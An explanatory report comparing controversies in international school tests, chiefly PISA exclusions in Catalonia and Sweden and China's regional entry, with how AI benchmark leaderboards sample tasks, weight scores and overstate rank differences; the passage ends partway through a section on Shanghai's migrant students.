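# What international school-test controversies teach about AI benchmark leaderboards

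## How do school tests and AI leaderboards turn answers into a ranking?

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries, has run it since 2000, normally every three years. The public mostly sees the results in a league table of countries. An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models, the trained systems behind products such as chatbots. Many leaderboards rank models by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Others rank them by users' votes.

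Researchers and companies cite leaderboard positions as evidence of progress, much as education ministers cite PISA. Either ranking can mislead when someone chooses who or what to count, or when the countries or companies being ranked prepare specifically for the test. International school tests have a long record of disputes over both problems. How much of that record applies to AI depends on how similar the two kinds of ranking are, starting with how they are calculated.

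### From students to a country's score

The OECD published the results of PISA 2025, the largest round so far, in September 2026. More than 760,000 students took the test in 91 countries and economies ("economies" covers places such as Macao), and they represented about 33 million 15-year-olds in school. At the launch, Mathias Cormann (2026), the OECD's secretary-general, compared the exercise to an opinion poll.

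Like a poll, PISA starts from a target population, the group its scores are meant to describe. This group is students aged between 15 years 3 months and 16 years 2 months at the start of testing, whatever their grade. Each country first samples schools, then students within those schools. A school's chance of selection is proportional to its number of eligible students. If one school has 400 eligible students and another has 100, the first is four times as likely to be chosen. But if 40 students sit the test in any chosen school, each student in the larger school then has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, compared with 4 in 10 in the smaller one, so all 500 students have the same overall chance of being tested.

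*PISA 2025* (2026), the national report for England by the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment and UCL Institute of Education, describes a plan to test 40 students in each of 200 schools. Each school had two similar schools in reserve in case it refused. The final sample was 5,619 students from 183 schools. Statisticians then weight the answers so that students who had a smaller chance of selection count for more. The weights also compensate, as far as possible, for schools and students that did not take part.

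The students do not all answer the same items (an item is one question or task). The two-hour test is adaptive, so a student who does well on an early block of items tends to get harder ones later. Counting correct answers would not be a fair way to compare students, so the OECD uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that place the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers on one scale. Students do not receive personal marks. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* explains that the OECD generates several "plausible values" for each student, which reflect the uncertainty left by a short test, and uses them only to estimate results for groups.

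The scale has no natural unit. The OECD fitted it so that scores have means around 500 points and standard deviations around 100. In 2025 the average science score across OECD countries was 482. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that students of this age gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, but warns against applying that figure mechanically to gaps between countries. The same chapter reports that 258 points separate the 90th and 10th percentiles in science in an average OECD country, while only 124 points separate the highest and lowest OECD country means.

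Every mean also has a margin of error. The OECD's *How PISA results are reported*, written for the 2018 round, puts the error from sampling students at two to three points for most countries, and the error from using a limited set of items at less than one point. If two countries each have a sampling error of 2.5 points, their means must differ by about seven points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Comparisons between rounds have a further error, because the items change and the OECD has to link the old scale to the new one. For reading in 2018, this link error was at least 3.5 points, more than the sampling error of most countries.

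This report refers to two international tests other than PISA. TIMSS (Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study) tests fourth- and eighth-graders in mathematics and science every four years, and PIRLS (Progress in International Reading Literacy Study) tests fourth-graders in reading every five years.

### Three kinds of AI leaderboard

The simplest leaderboard reports the share of a fixed set of tasks that each model gets right. MMLU, an older and widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Newer benchmarks use longer tasks. In Terminal-Bench, a model works on a task by typing commands into a computer, and a program checks the result. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, lists 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.0, each run three times. The score is "pass@1",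 the share of single attempts that succeed.

The benchmarks that Artificial Analysis combines range in size from 40 tasks to 3,000 questions. On a benchmark with 66 tasks, each task is worth 1.5 percentage points. Suppose a model always solves the same half of them and never solves the rest. If the 66 tasks were drawn at random from a larger pool of similar tasks, the model's 50% score would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and running the same tasks again would not reduce it. With 3,000 questions, the margin would be about two points.

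Arena, a website earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, works by votes. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. There is no answer key, so the result measures what users prefer, which may or may not be what is correct. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the platform to researchers. Its operators first rated models with Elo, the system used in chess, and later moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo first proposed in 1929 and which Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) gives it in two equivalent forms:

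$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_i - x_j)}}, \qquad \pi_i = e^{x_i}$$

Each model $i$ has one unknown strength $x_i$, and the software looks for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Arena stretches the strengths onto a chess-style scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

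$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

*Arena-Rank*, the release note for LMArena's ranking code, includes a top ten based on votes published in July 2025, though newer models have since replaced those listed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first with 1,124 points and Grok 4 was third with 1,093. With a 31-point lead, Gemini should win about 54 of every 100 decided votes between the two. Against the tenth-place model, which trailed it by 63 points, it should win about 59.

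The formula lets Arena rate two models that have never been paired with each other, provided each has been paired with others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names two of the assumptions this requires: the pairings are an unbiased sample, and preferences are transitive, so that if model A beats B and B beats C, A must also beat C.

An index averages several benchmarks into one number. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each of which counts for a quarter. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, uses the example of the model Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in those categories and 26.0 overall. The equal weights are a choice, and if knowledge work counted for 40% and the other three categories for 20% each, the same answers would score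 29.0.

The tests in the index also change. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the largest weight in version 4.1, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, but version 5.0.1 omits it. In the current index, 15% of the score comes from a benchmark scored partly through head-to-head comparisons judged by AI models. The OECD avoids having to weight subjects by ranking countries separately in each one. This affected even first place in 2025, when the Chinese entry (Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) led in science and mathematics and Singapore led in reading.

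### What corresponds to what

| | PISA | AI leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit ranked | A country or economy | A model, in one version and at one setting |
| Population | All 15-year-olds in school | All tasks of the kind the benchmark should represent; on Arena, all requests users might make |
| Sample | Schools, then students within them | The tasks in the benchmark, or the votes on record |
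| Exclusion | Leaving out a school or student on purpose, for example because of a disability or the test language | Leaving out tasks, or keeping some models' results off the table |
| Taking part | Selected schools and students agree to sit the test | A developer makes a model available, and someone runs it |
| Preparation | Lessons or practice aimed at the test | Training on the benchmark's tasks or on close imitations |

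The table's comparison is only rough, and the row on samples doesn't show the largest difference, which is in what gets sampled. PISA samples students from a population, and most of the error in a country's mean comes from which students were drawn. An AI benchmark tests a single model, which the operator can rerun as often as the budget allows, with no memory of the last attempt. Instead, the benchmark's tasks are the sample, and they have to represent a larger set of tasks. An education ministry can draw schools at random from a list, but nobody has a list of all programming jobs or all scientific questions, so benchmark makers pick tasks they can write, collect and score.

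A ranking's margin of error depends on what the test questions are taken to represent, as Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) showed with MMLU in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*. They gave 15 models 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, with every question put in 100 different wordings, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. When they treated each answer as a separate observation, every model appeared to have a distinct and certain rank. Then they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of the subjects that a test of knowledge might have covered. The scores stayed the same, but the possible ranks now overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The first calculation holds only for those particular questions. Most leaderboard readers need the second, because they want to know how the models would do on new questions. Changing the wording made much less difference than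 changing the subject.

The test-taker is also harder to define on a leaderboard than in an international school test. A country has one cohort of 15-year-olds and one set of results per round, while a model comes in successive versions, often with a choice of how long it reasons before answering, and runs inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies tools, prompts and retries. In LMArena's top ten, three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro hold first, second and sixth place. Artificial Analysis fixes many of these choices itself, including a limit of 500 steps per task in one benchmark and up to 30 automatic retries when a connection fails. It still adds a setting to the model's name in its published results, as in "GPT-5.5 (xhigh)", because the name alone does not identify what it tested. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, limits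 the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public.

### Why ranks exaggerate small differences

A ranking places each entry one step below the last, however much their scores differ. In PISA 2025 science, first place is 37 points ahead of second, while Australia and New Zealand have the same rounded score of 509 but appear on different lines of the table.

The United States came 13th with 502 points. The OECD's comparisons put seven systems reliably above it and 70 reliably below. The other 13, from the United Kingdom in 8th place (511) to Belgium in 21st (490), are statistically indistinguishable from it, so on this evidence the American rank could be anything from 8th to 21st. Finland scored only two points higher but is statistically indistinguishable from just five systems, which suggests that the American mean is less precise than Finland's.

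Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, turned this kind of count into a formal method. For country $j$ among $p$ countries, let $N_j^-$ be the set of countries that score significantly higher and $N_j^+$ the set that score significantly lower. The rank of $j$ then lies between

$$|N_j^-| + 1 \quad \text{and} \quad p - |N_j^+|.$$

For the United States, the range runs from 7 + 1 = 8 to 91 − 70 = 21. The full method is stricter than the OECD's table because it widens the margins until all of a country's comparisons hold at once with 95% confidence. It could therefore only widen the American range or leave it unchanged. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, by Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, re-examined the academic ranking of developed countries and found that the conclusions about which did best and worst held up fairly well. A single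 place means least in the middle of the ranking, where many countries have similar scores.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the same mathematics to language models. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured how stable the ranking of 16 models was on a coding benchmark. It resampled the problems and runs at random 2,000 times and ranked the models again each time. Only 3 of the 15 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking were separated with 95% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 86.7% against 86.1% for o4-mini, but it finished first in only 57% of the resamples.

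Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Under this rule, o3, in fourth place among LMArena's ten models from 2025, has a spread from second to ninth. Epoch AI, a research group, also publishes lower and upper bounds for the scores in its index.

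Comparing intervals by eye is still a crude test. All models on a benchmark answer the same items, so a better test is to calculate the difference between two models on each item and check whether the average difference is reliably above zero. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a comparison of how well systems pick the right meaning of an ambiguous word, points out that this paired test can show which of two systems is better even when their intervals overlap. In its own results the opposite happened more often, with separate intervals but no reliable difference. A statistically reliable difference can also be too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini's first calculation gave middle-ranked models firm places although their accuracies were nearly equal, and they suggest setting a minimum gap in advance, for example two percentage points, below which models count as equivalent.

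Ranks can also move when scores do not. England scored 492 in PISA mathematics in both 2022 and 2025, but Schools Week reported that it had climbed a place to tenth. The American science score in 2025 was not significantly different from 2022 or 2006, yet K-12 Dive quoted an official calling 2025 the high point of the country's international ranking in science. Chalkbeat's *U.S. moves up in PISA test score rankings* (2026) explained in its headline that other countries were doing worse. A country also gains a place whenever a higher-scoring one does not take part. On AI leaderboards, each release changes the list of models, so an unchanged model can slip several places in a few months.

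## What happens to a country's score when weaker students are left out?

A country's mean score can also rise without any student learning more, if students who would have scored low do not sit the test. Catalonia, a region of Spain that runs its own schools and normally gets its own PISA results, is an extreme recent case. In PISA 2025 its schools exempted 591 of the 2,545 students in the sample, or 23.2%, although the OECD allows only 5%. Catalonia's science score rose by 25 points, more than students of this age usually gain in a year, while Spain's fell by 8.

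### Whom the rules let schools excuse

Some exclusion is unavoidable, and much of it is humane. A student who arrived from abroad last month and can't yet read the test language would get the science items wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with science. Two hours of that would be unpleasant for the student and would tell the OECD nothing. The OECD's *A review of the PISA 2018 Technical Standards in regards to exclusion* (2021) defines the main grounds on which a school may excuse someone:

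- **Functional disability.** The student has a moderate to severe permanent physical disability and cannot take the test. Students with such a disability who can respond should take part.
- **Intellectual disability.** Qualified staff have confirmed a cognitive, behavioural or emotional disability that leaves the student unable to follow even the general instructions.
- **Insufficient experience of the test language.** The student is not a native speaker, has limited proficiency and has had less than one year of instruction in the language. All three conditions must hold.

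A national team can add its own exclusion category if PISA's sampling contractor approves, and some have done this for dyslexia. Teams may also leave out whole schools that are too remote, are unsuitable for testing, or teach only students whom the rules would excuse anyway. They may not exclude students for poor marks or ordinary bad behaviour.

These definitions still leave a lot to judgement. Someone has to decide whether an emotional disability prevents a student from following instructions, and school systems differ in how readily they diagnose one. Two countries with identical students could therefore report different means, although the cap limits the difference.

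Under the 5% limit, the OECD's *The PISA target population, the PISA samples, and the definition of schools*, an annex to the 2022 results, allows up to 2.5% of the target population to be left out through excluded schools and another 2.5% through students excused within participating schools. The annex also estimates how much exclusion raises a country's mean score if weaker students are more likely to be left out. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 or 0.5 between performance and the tendency to be excluded, the mean is 3 to 5 points too high at an exclusion rate of 5% and 6 to 10 points too high at 10%.

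Five points is more than the sampling error of most national means, so exclusion can distort a country's score even within the cap. In 2022, 31 countries and economies excluded less than 2% of their students. Under the OECD's higher assumption, a country that excludes 5% gains about four points over one that excludes 1%, even though both follow the rules.

### How Catalonia lost almost a quarter of its sample

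The OECD's contractors, Spain's education ministry and the Catalan authorities all helped prepare the Catalan sample. But after the usual random draws of schools and students, each of the 51 chosen schools decided for itself which students to excuse, and nobody validated those decisions, according to Catalan News' *Incident in PISA tests mean Catalan results not comparable with other territories* (2026).

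Schools excused 493 students for a cognitive, behavioural or emotional disability, 92 for insufficient command of the language and 6 for a physical disability. The first group alone makes up 19.4% of the sample, nearly four times the overall cap on exclusions. Even the language exemptions, at 3.6%, exceed the 2.5% that the OECD allows for all exclusions within schools.

Spain's National Institute for Educational Evaluation (INEE) noticed the high exclusion rate while testing was still under way. *Catalonia was warned seven times to correct the error* (2026), in the Catalan newspaper *Ara*, reports the findings of a later investigation by the Catalan education department. Officials had briefed the schools without explicitly mentioning the 5% limit. On 9 April 2025, in the second week of a testing period that ran until 16 May, INEE told the Catalan evaluation council that the rate was too high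 and asked it to remind schools to excuse only students who could not possibly understand or take the test. The council answered that it was passing the message on, but the investigators found no evidence that it had. INEE warned the council up to seven times. A last technical report went out on 30 May, after testing had ended, and there is no record of further correspondence on the subject.

A new agency took over from the council that summer. Its director first heard of a "technical incident" in February 2026. The group that reviews PISA data assessed the 2025 round that same month, according to the OECD's *Reader's Guide*. In June INEE sent the agency detailed data showing that only 5 of the 51 schools had kept within the limit. The public learned of the problem on 24 July. According to Ara, the Catalan government's spokesperson, Sílvia Paneque, said the government had known since March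 but had not wanted to "inform without evidence".

The OECD left Catalonia out of its international reports. Spain's education ministry printed Catalonia's scores in the national report, separately from those of the other regions, and warned readers not to compare them with other territories or earlier rounds. Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that the students had taken the test and that leaving the region out would mean ignoring their results. Another Spanish region, Murcia, had excluded 13% of students. The OECD published Murcia's results with a note that they might be too high.

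So exceeding 5% leads to a review, and the reviewers can accept the data, attach a warning or withhold the result from the tables.

### How many points could the exclusions be worth?

Nobody knows what the 591 students would have scored. It is possible, though, to work out how much their absence could matter. Let $e$ be the share of students excluded, and let $d$ be the number of points by which they would, on average, have scored below the students who took the test. If the tested students have a mean of $T$, the mean for everyone is

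$$(1-e)\,T + e\,(T-d) = T - e\,d$$

and the published score is too high by $e \times d$. (The same identity holds for tasks dropped from an AI benchmark, with percentages in place of PISA points.)

If $d = 100$, about one standard deviation on the PISA scale, the published mean is 5 points too high at the cap, 13 in Murcia and 23 in Catalonia. The table applies this to Catalonia's scores. Its last two rows are illustrations, not corrected results.

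| | Science | Reading | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalonia 2022 | 477 | 462 | 469 |
| Catalonia 2025, tested students only | 502 | 473 | 474 |
| Apparent gain | 25 | 11 | 5 |
| Spain 2025 | 477 | 451 | 457 |
| OECD average 2025 | 482 | 461 | 463 |
| Value of $d$ that would erase the gain | 108 | 47 | 22 |
| Catalonia 2025 if $d = 100$ | 479 | 450 | 451 |

Catalonia's published scores are above the OECD average in all three subjects. With $d = 100$, its scores fall below that average in all three and are close to those of Spain as a whole.

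The value of 108 for science is based on the simplifying assumption that schools excluded nobody in 2022. But Ara's *The alteration of the PISA sample in Catalonia* (2026) gives Spain's exclusion rate that year as 4.02%. If Catalonia's was the same, only the extra 19 percentage points in exclusions can explain a change between the two rounds, and $d$ would have to be about 130.

Is a gap that large possible? The extreme case is one in which schools remove exactly the lowest scorers. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, the published mean is then too high by

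$$100 \times \frac{\varphi(z_e)}{1-e}$$

where $z_e$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a share $e$ below it, and $\varphi(z_e)$ is the height of the curve there. This gives about 11 points at 5%, 24 at 13% and 40 at 23.2%. For Catalonia, 40 points corresponds to a $d$ of 171. No real set of schools could reach this limit, because they would need to know every student's PISA score before the test.

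The OECD's model in effect multiplies this upper bound by an assumed correlation. Extended to a rate of 23.2%, it gives an error of 12 to 20 points for Catalonia. For a 4% rate in 2022, it gives 3 to 5 points, so the artificial gain between the rounds would be roughly 9 to 15 points. That would more than explain the 5-point rise in mathematics, which could be sampling error anyway, and might explain the 11-point rise in reading. At least 10 points of the science gain would remain unexplained.

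A flat score may also be the wrong baseline. Ara's *Free fall in PISA tests* (2026) reports that Spain lost 8 points in science, 23 in reading and 16 in mathematics between 2022 and 2025. If Catalonia really fell by the same amounts, the exclusions must have raised its scores by 33, 34 and 21 points. The first two are uncomfortably close to the 40-point maximum. Perhaps Catalan students did hold up better than the rest of Spain, or perhaps the sample of 51 schools was a strong one. We can't tell from the published scores how much each explanation contributes, which is a good reason to leave Catalonia's scores out of comparisons instead of trying to adjust them.

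The problem also affects Spain's own result, though less, because the Catalan students who took the test still count towards the national mean. Ara's *Upside down in the PISA tests* (2026) reports that the Catalan department maintains the error does not affect how well the sample represents Spain. But about a sixth of Spain's population lives in Catalonia, so if $d$ is 100, the missing students raise the Spanish mean by almost 4 points, half as much as Spain's published fall in science.

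### How common is it to exceed the cap?

Catalonia's rate was exceptional, but in 2022 sixteen countries and economies exceeded 5%. The highest rate, 14.9%, came from the parts of Ukraine where testing was possible, and almost all of those exclusions were due to the war. The next five highest were in northern Europe. In the table, the rates come from the OECD's annex, the reasons from Ara's summary, and the last column from a second annex that lists the outcome of the OECD's data review.

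| | Excluded in 2022 | Main reason reported | Result published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 11.6% | More students with diagnosed dyslexia, whose electronic reading aids did not work with the test | With a warning |
| Netherlands | 8.4% | Disabilities for which the test had no adaptation | With a warning |
| Latvia | 7.9% | Many students studying remotely | With a warning |
| Sweden | 7.4% | Not established | Without a warning |
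| Norway | 7.3% | Intellectual disabilities and limited command of the language | Without a warning |

The reviewers could not rule out "more than minimal bias" in Denmark, Latvia and the Netherlands, where too few schools had also agreed to take part. They judged that the exclusion rates in Sweden and Norway did not matter much. Latvia's and Sweden's rates differ by half a percentage point, which changes the mean by half a point if $d$ is 100. A reader who sees a warning for Latvia but not for Sweden could easily imagine a bigger difference in quality than the rates suggest.

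The OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* advises caution with six countries that each missed at least one sampling standard: Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States. The note doesn't specify which standards each country missed, and in some cases the problem may be a low response rate rather than exclusions.

Exclusions are at least part of the problem in Norway. *PISA 2025: Estonia Held. The Rest of the North Did Not* (2026), on the news site The Northern Voices, reports that Norway excluded 10.4% of eligible students, up from 2.7% in 2000, 5.9% in 2009, 6.7% in 2015 and 7.3% in 2022. Fredrik Jensen, who leads PISA in Norway, estimated that the country would have scored about four points lower if it had kept to the 2015 rate. The rate has risen by 3.7 percentage points since 2015, so his estimate implies a $d$ of roughly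 110 for the additional students. That figure is rounded and comes from one country. Catalan schools excluded more than twice as large a share, so they probably left out more able students as well, and the average gap for their excluded students may well have been smaller.

Exclusions can also hide part of a decline in a country's scores. Norway's 2025 reading score was its lowest ever, 24 points below its 2022 score. Its exclusion rate rose over the same three years, so the real decline was probably a few points larger.

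Exclusion rates do not capture every missing student. Some weaker students are absent on test day, and some schools refuse to take part. John Jerrim, writing for FFT Education Datalab, an English education research group, estimated that the PISA 2018 samples contained too few low achievers, and that this raised mean scores by around 10 points in England and 15 in Wales.

### Sweden's disputed exclusions in 2018

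Sweden excluded 11.09% of its students in PISA 2018, and the OECD published the results as reliable. In June 2020 the Swedish newspaper Expressen alleged that the country had kept too many immigrant students out of the test. Sweden's education ministry asked the OECD to review the matter, and the OECD defended its original decision in a reply finalized in March 2021. It said that reviewers had accepted Sweden's unusually large intake of immigrants and refugees as the reason for the high exclusion rate, and that Sweden had missed only one other standard, which did not compromise the data.

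Part of the disagreement was that Expressen had understood that students must take the test once they have lived in the country for a year, while the OECD said the rule meant a year of instruction in the test language. In Sweden, new arrivals could spend up to two years in preparatory classes, learning Swedish as a second language, before joining classes taught in Swedish. Under the OECD's reading, a student might still qualify for exclusion after as long as three years in a Swedish school.

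The OECD then estimated how many students Sweden had excluded because of language and how many it could have excluded under the rule, and the two numbers were similar. It had to estimate them because Swedish data protection law prevented the country from disclosing why it had excluded each student, and no official figures existed on how many had received less than a year of teaching in Swedish. This shows only that language could explain the 11%. Sweden's National Audit Office examined the exclusions in 2021 and concluded that they had not followed the OECD's criteria and could have affected the results significantly.

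The second problem with the OECD's defence is that a good reason for excluding students does not make the mean more accurate. This would be true even if every excluded student had been a recent refugee. By the OECD's own later figures, a 10% exclusion rate adds 6 to 10 points. It seems reasonable to argue that a Swedish science score should describe only students who have had a fair chance to learn Swedish, and that counting last year's arrivals would penalise a country for taking in refugees. But that changes the target population, and the OECD would have to apply the change to every country. When it did a version of this calculation for 2022, setting language exclusions aside, the exclusion rates of Switzerland, Türkiye and the United States fell back under 5%, but Sweden's did not.

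Sweden's exclusion rate fell from 11.09% to 7.4% between the two rounds, as we would expect if a temporary rise in arrivals had caused part of it. Some of the students excluded in 2018 might also have been able to take the test. PISA offered a one-hour booklet with items better suited to students with special needs, which fourteen countries and economies used but Sweden did not.

### Mistakes, diagnoses and motives

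In all of these cases, exclusions could have raised the score and looked like progress without anyone intending it. In Denmark, more students were diagnosed with dyslexia and learned to read with electronic aids, and they were excluded because the test didn't support those aids. A test that did would bring many of them back. The Danish mean might well drop as a result, which could look like a decline even though Danish students knew as much as before.

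For Catalonia, the evidence so far points to negligence. On the day it announced the error, the department denied manipulating or concealing any data. It suggested that schools might have confused the PISA rules with those of a Catalan test held around the same time, which allows more exemptions. The Catalan ombudsman, Esther Giménez-Salinas, opened her own inquiry six days later. According to Ara's *The ombudswoman acts ex officio and investigates Education* (2026), she asked for the documents schools had received before the test. 3CatInfo's *La síndica de greuges investiga el nyap en les proves PISA* (2026) reports that she doubted the department's explanation.

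The department's inquiry blamed its own officials. The minister, Esther Niubó, cited errors of interpretation and oversight and cleared the schools of responsibility (Catalan News, *Education minister dismisses top official over PISA errors*, 2026). She opened disciplinary proceedings against three people for neglecting their duties, but nobody is accused of falsifying anything. She also replaced the department's secretary general, though she said this was not "directly" about PISA.

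The school-level data fit that account fairly well. Since 46 of 51 schools were over the limit, a shared misunderstanding is more likely than cheating by a few, and the inquiry found that officials had failed to spell out the limit. The unanswered warnings are harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because INEE had told the council exactly what was wrong while there was still time to act. The department was also investigating itself, and USTEC, the largest teachers' union, demanded an independent audit. The union said that inclusion does not mean "making vulnerable students disappear from statistics".

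Schools mostly excuse students who would have scored low, so wrongly granted exemptions push the mean up, whether the school was careless or dishonest. Even innocent mistakes therefore don't cancel out as random survey errors tend to. People who see only the improved score have little reason to complain. This is an argument for checking exemptions during the testing period, whether or not the people granting them are trusted. Catalonia has since set up a commission that will validate exemptions for every test.

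On 23 September, two weeks after the results came out, the Catalan president, Salvador Illa, called the council's failure a serious error and accepted that there had been time to correct it (Daviu, 2026, *Illa reconoce el "error grave" del Consejo de Evaluación por el fiasco*). Catalonia will have to wait for the 2029 round to get valid PISA results, according to *Educació no sap encara les causes de l'error en les proves PISA* (Daviu, 2026).

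## Can a few regions stand for a whole country?

Catalan schools removed students from a sample that should have represented the whole region. In mainland China, most students could not be selected at all, because PISA takes place in only a few regions. The current Chinese entry, which the OECD lists as "B-S-J-Z (China)", covers the cities of Beijing and Shanghai and the eastern provinces of Jiangsu and Zhejiang.

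### How China's rank moved with its regions

Mainland China has never taken part in PISA as a whole country, and the participating regions have changed. The ranks up to 2018 in this table appear in JMDedu's *China No. 1 on 2018 PISA*, an interview with Andreas Schleicher, the OECD official in charge of PISA.

| Round | Mainland regions with published results | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | Shanghai | 1st in all three subjects |
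| 2012 | Shanghai | 1st in all three subjects |
| 2015 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Guangdong | 10th in science |
| 2018 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang | 1st in all three subjects |
| 2022 | None | – |
| 2025 | Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang | 1st in science (597) and mathematics (612), 2nd in reading (527) |

In *PISA's China Problem* (2013), Tom Loveless, an education researcher then at the Brookings Institution, wrote that Shanghai had about 1.7% of China's population. He became the most persistent critic of how the OECD presented the Chinese results. In *The Children PISA Ignores in China* (2019), he put the population of the four current regions at 180 million, or 13% of the country.

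Their share of China's teenagers is probably smaller. OECD's *Exclusions and coverage ratios*, an annex to the 2018 results, counts 1.22 million 15-year-olds in the four regions. Loveless cites World Bank figures showing that children under 15 make up 18% of China's population. That averages about 1.2% for each year of age, which implies nearly 17 million 15-year-olds nationally. The four regions would have about 7% of them.

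The regions are also unusually rich and urban. All four are among China's five wealthiest provinces, according to a post published by NORRAG, an education policy network. Only 4.9% of the students tested there in 2018 lived in villages or rural areas with fewer than 3,000 people, while Loveless puts the rural share of China's population at roughly 41%.

Between 2015 and 2018, Zhejiang replaced Guangdong among the Chinese regions tested, and the Chinese scores rose by at least 60 points in every subject, about three times what students of this age gain in a year. Loveless reports that Chinese education experts attributed the rise to the swap, because Guangdong has many migrant workers and its north resembles China's poorer interior.

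The swap may not explain all of it, though. Suppose Guangdong supplied half the students in the 2015 result, and Zhejiang's students do as well as those in the other three regions. For the swap alone to add 60 points, Guangdong would have to average 120 points less than the others. A gap that large is possible, but it is almost as big as the one between the highest and lowest OECD countries in science in 2025. The OECD published only a combined figure for 2015, as the China scholar Schulte points out, so outsiders can't check how far apart the regions were.

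### What the tested regions reveal about the rest

Let $p$ be the share of a country's students who live in the tested regions, $R$ the average score there, and $U$ the average everywhere else. The national mean is

$$M = pR + (1-p)\,U$$

In an invented country where 13% of students live in regions that average 590 and the rest average 480, the national mean would be 0.13 × 590 + 0.87 × 480, or about 494. In the 2025 science table, a score of 590 would rank above Singapore, while 494 would match Türkiye, which came 19th.

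The result from the tested regions is no guide to $U$, the average in the rest of the country. The national mean is 425 if $U$ is 400 and 555 if $U$ is 550. Testing more students in the same regions would make $R$ more precise but would not narrow this range. If the tested regions' share were 7% instead of 13%, the national mean in the original example would be 488.

So 597 can be an accurate science score for B-S-J-Z. It could also be accurate for China as a whole if the untested provinces did equally well, but nothing the OECD has published shows that they did.

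Some evidence about $U$ may exist. In December 2010 Schleicher told the Financial Times that PISA had taken place in 12 Chinese provinces, and that even some very poor areas came close to the OECD average. The OECD has not released the scores. A Chinese website leaked figures that supposedly came from other provinces, but PISA officials never confirmed them. According to a 2012 BBC report, the Chinese government had not allowed the OECD to publish the data. In a radio debate with Loveless in December 2013, Schleicher instead said that the Chinese authorities had been "experimenting with PISA" in other provinces and that the data were not representative. He said it was "complete nonsense" to suggest that the government had picked the provinces and then decided which scores to release. Loveless (2014), in *PISA's China Problem Continues*, compared these statements and asked for full disclosure.

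Even when a result is labelled as regional, its value depends on who chose the regions and when. If a government commits to one region before the test, readers at least know that the region is not typical. If it can look at twelve results and publish the best, the published score also benefits from luck. Developers who test several versions of an AI model and publish one raise the same suspicion. There is no proof that Shanghai's score was selected this way, and the city did so well again in 2012 that luck is an unlikely explanation for its 2009 score.

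### How "B-S-J-Z" becomes "China"

The OECD labels the Chinese result, but news coverage often drops the label. After the 2009 round, when the only mainland result came from Shanghai, TIME ran the headline "China Beats out Finland For Top Marks in Education". The New York Times warned readers that Shanghai was not representative, but Loveless complained that it wrote the rest of the article as if Shanghai were.

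Treating a few regions as the whole country also made China appear to decline in 2015. *China falls from top in global education ranking*, a South China Morning Post story by Li, reported a dramatic fall after Beijing, Jiangsu and Guangdong joined Shanghai in the survey. The story explained the reason, but the word "fall" suggests that students had become worse, when Shanghai's may have done just as well as before.

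The Star's *China's schoolchildren are now the smartest in the world* (2019) named the four regions in its text but not in its headline. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, fit the qualification into its headline for the same news, "World's Top Students Found in (Parts of) China". Critics inside the country had also objected, and Caixin Global included their complaint in the headline *China Tops Global Education Test Amid Persistent Criticism of Cherry Picking* (2019).

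In September 2026, writers were still inconsistent about whether to call the entry "China" or a group of regions. *Highs in the East, Lows in the West, and Concerns All Around* (Hatch and Banerjee, 2026), a review of press coverage, lists "China" among the usual high performers but refers in the next sentence to "China's four participating regions". Jiji Press' *Japanese Students Earn Top Scores among OECD Countries in PISA* calls the entry a "region grouping".

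### The dispute over Shanghai's missing teenagers

Loveless also doubted whether Shanghai's score represented the city itself. Under *hukou*, China's household registration system, access to many public services depends on where a person is registered. Families who move to a city keep the registration of their place of origin, and their children inherit it even if born in the city. By 2012 Shanghai had opened its primary and middle schools to migrants' children, but its academic high schools remained largely closed to them, and students had to take the university entrance exam in the province where they were registered. Many families therefore sent their children back to the countryside at around 15, the age at which PISA tests students.

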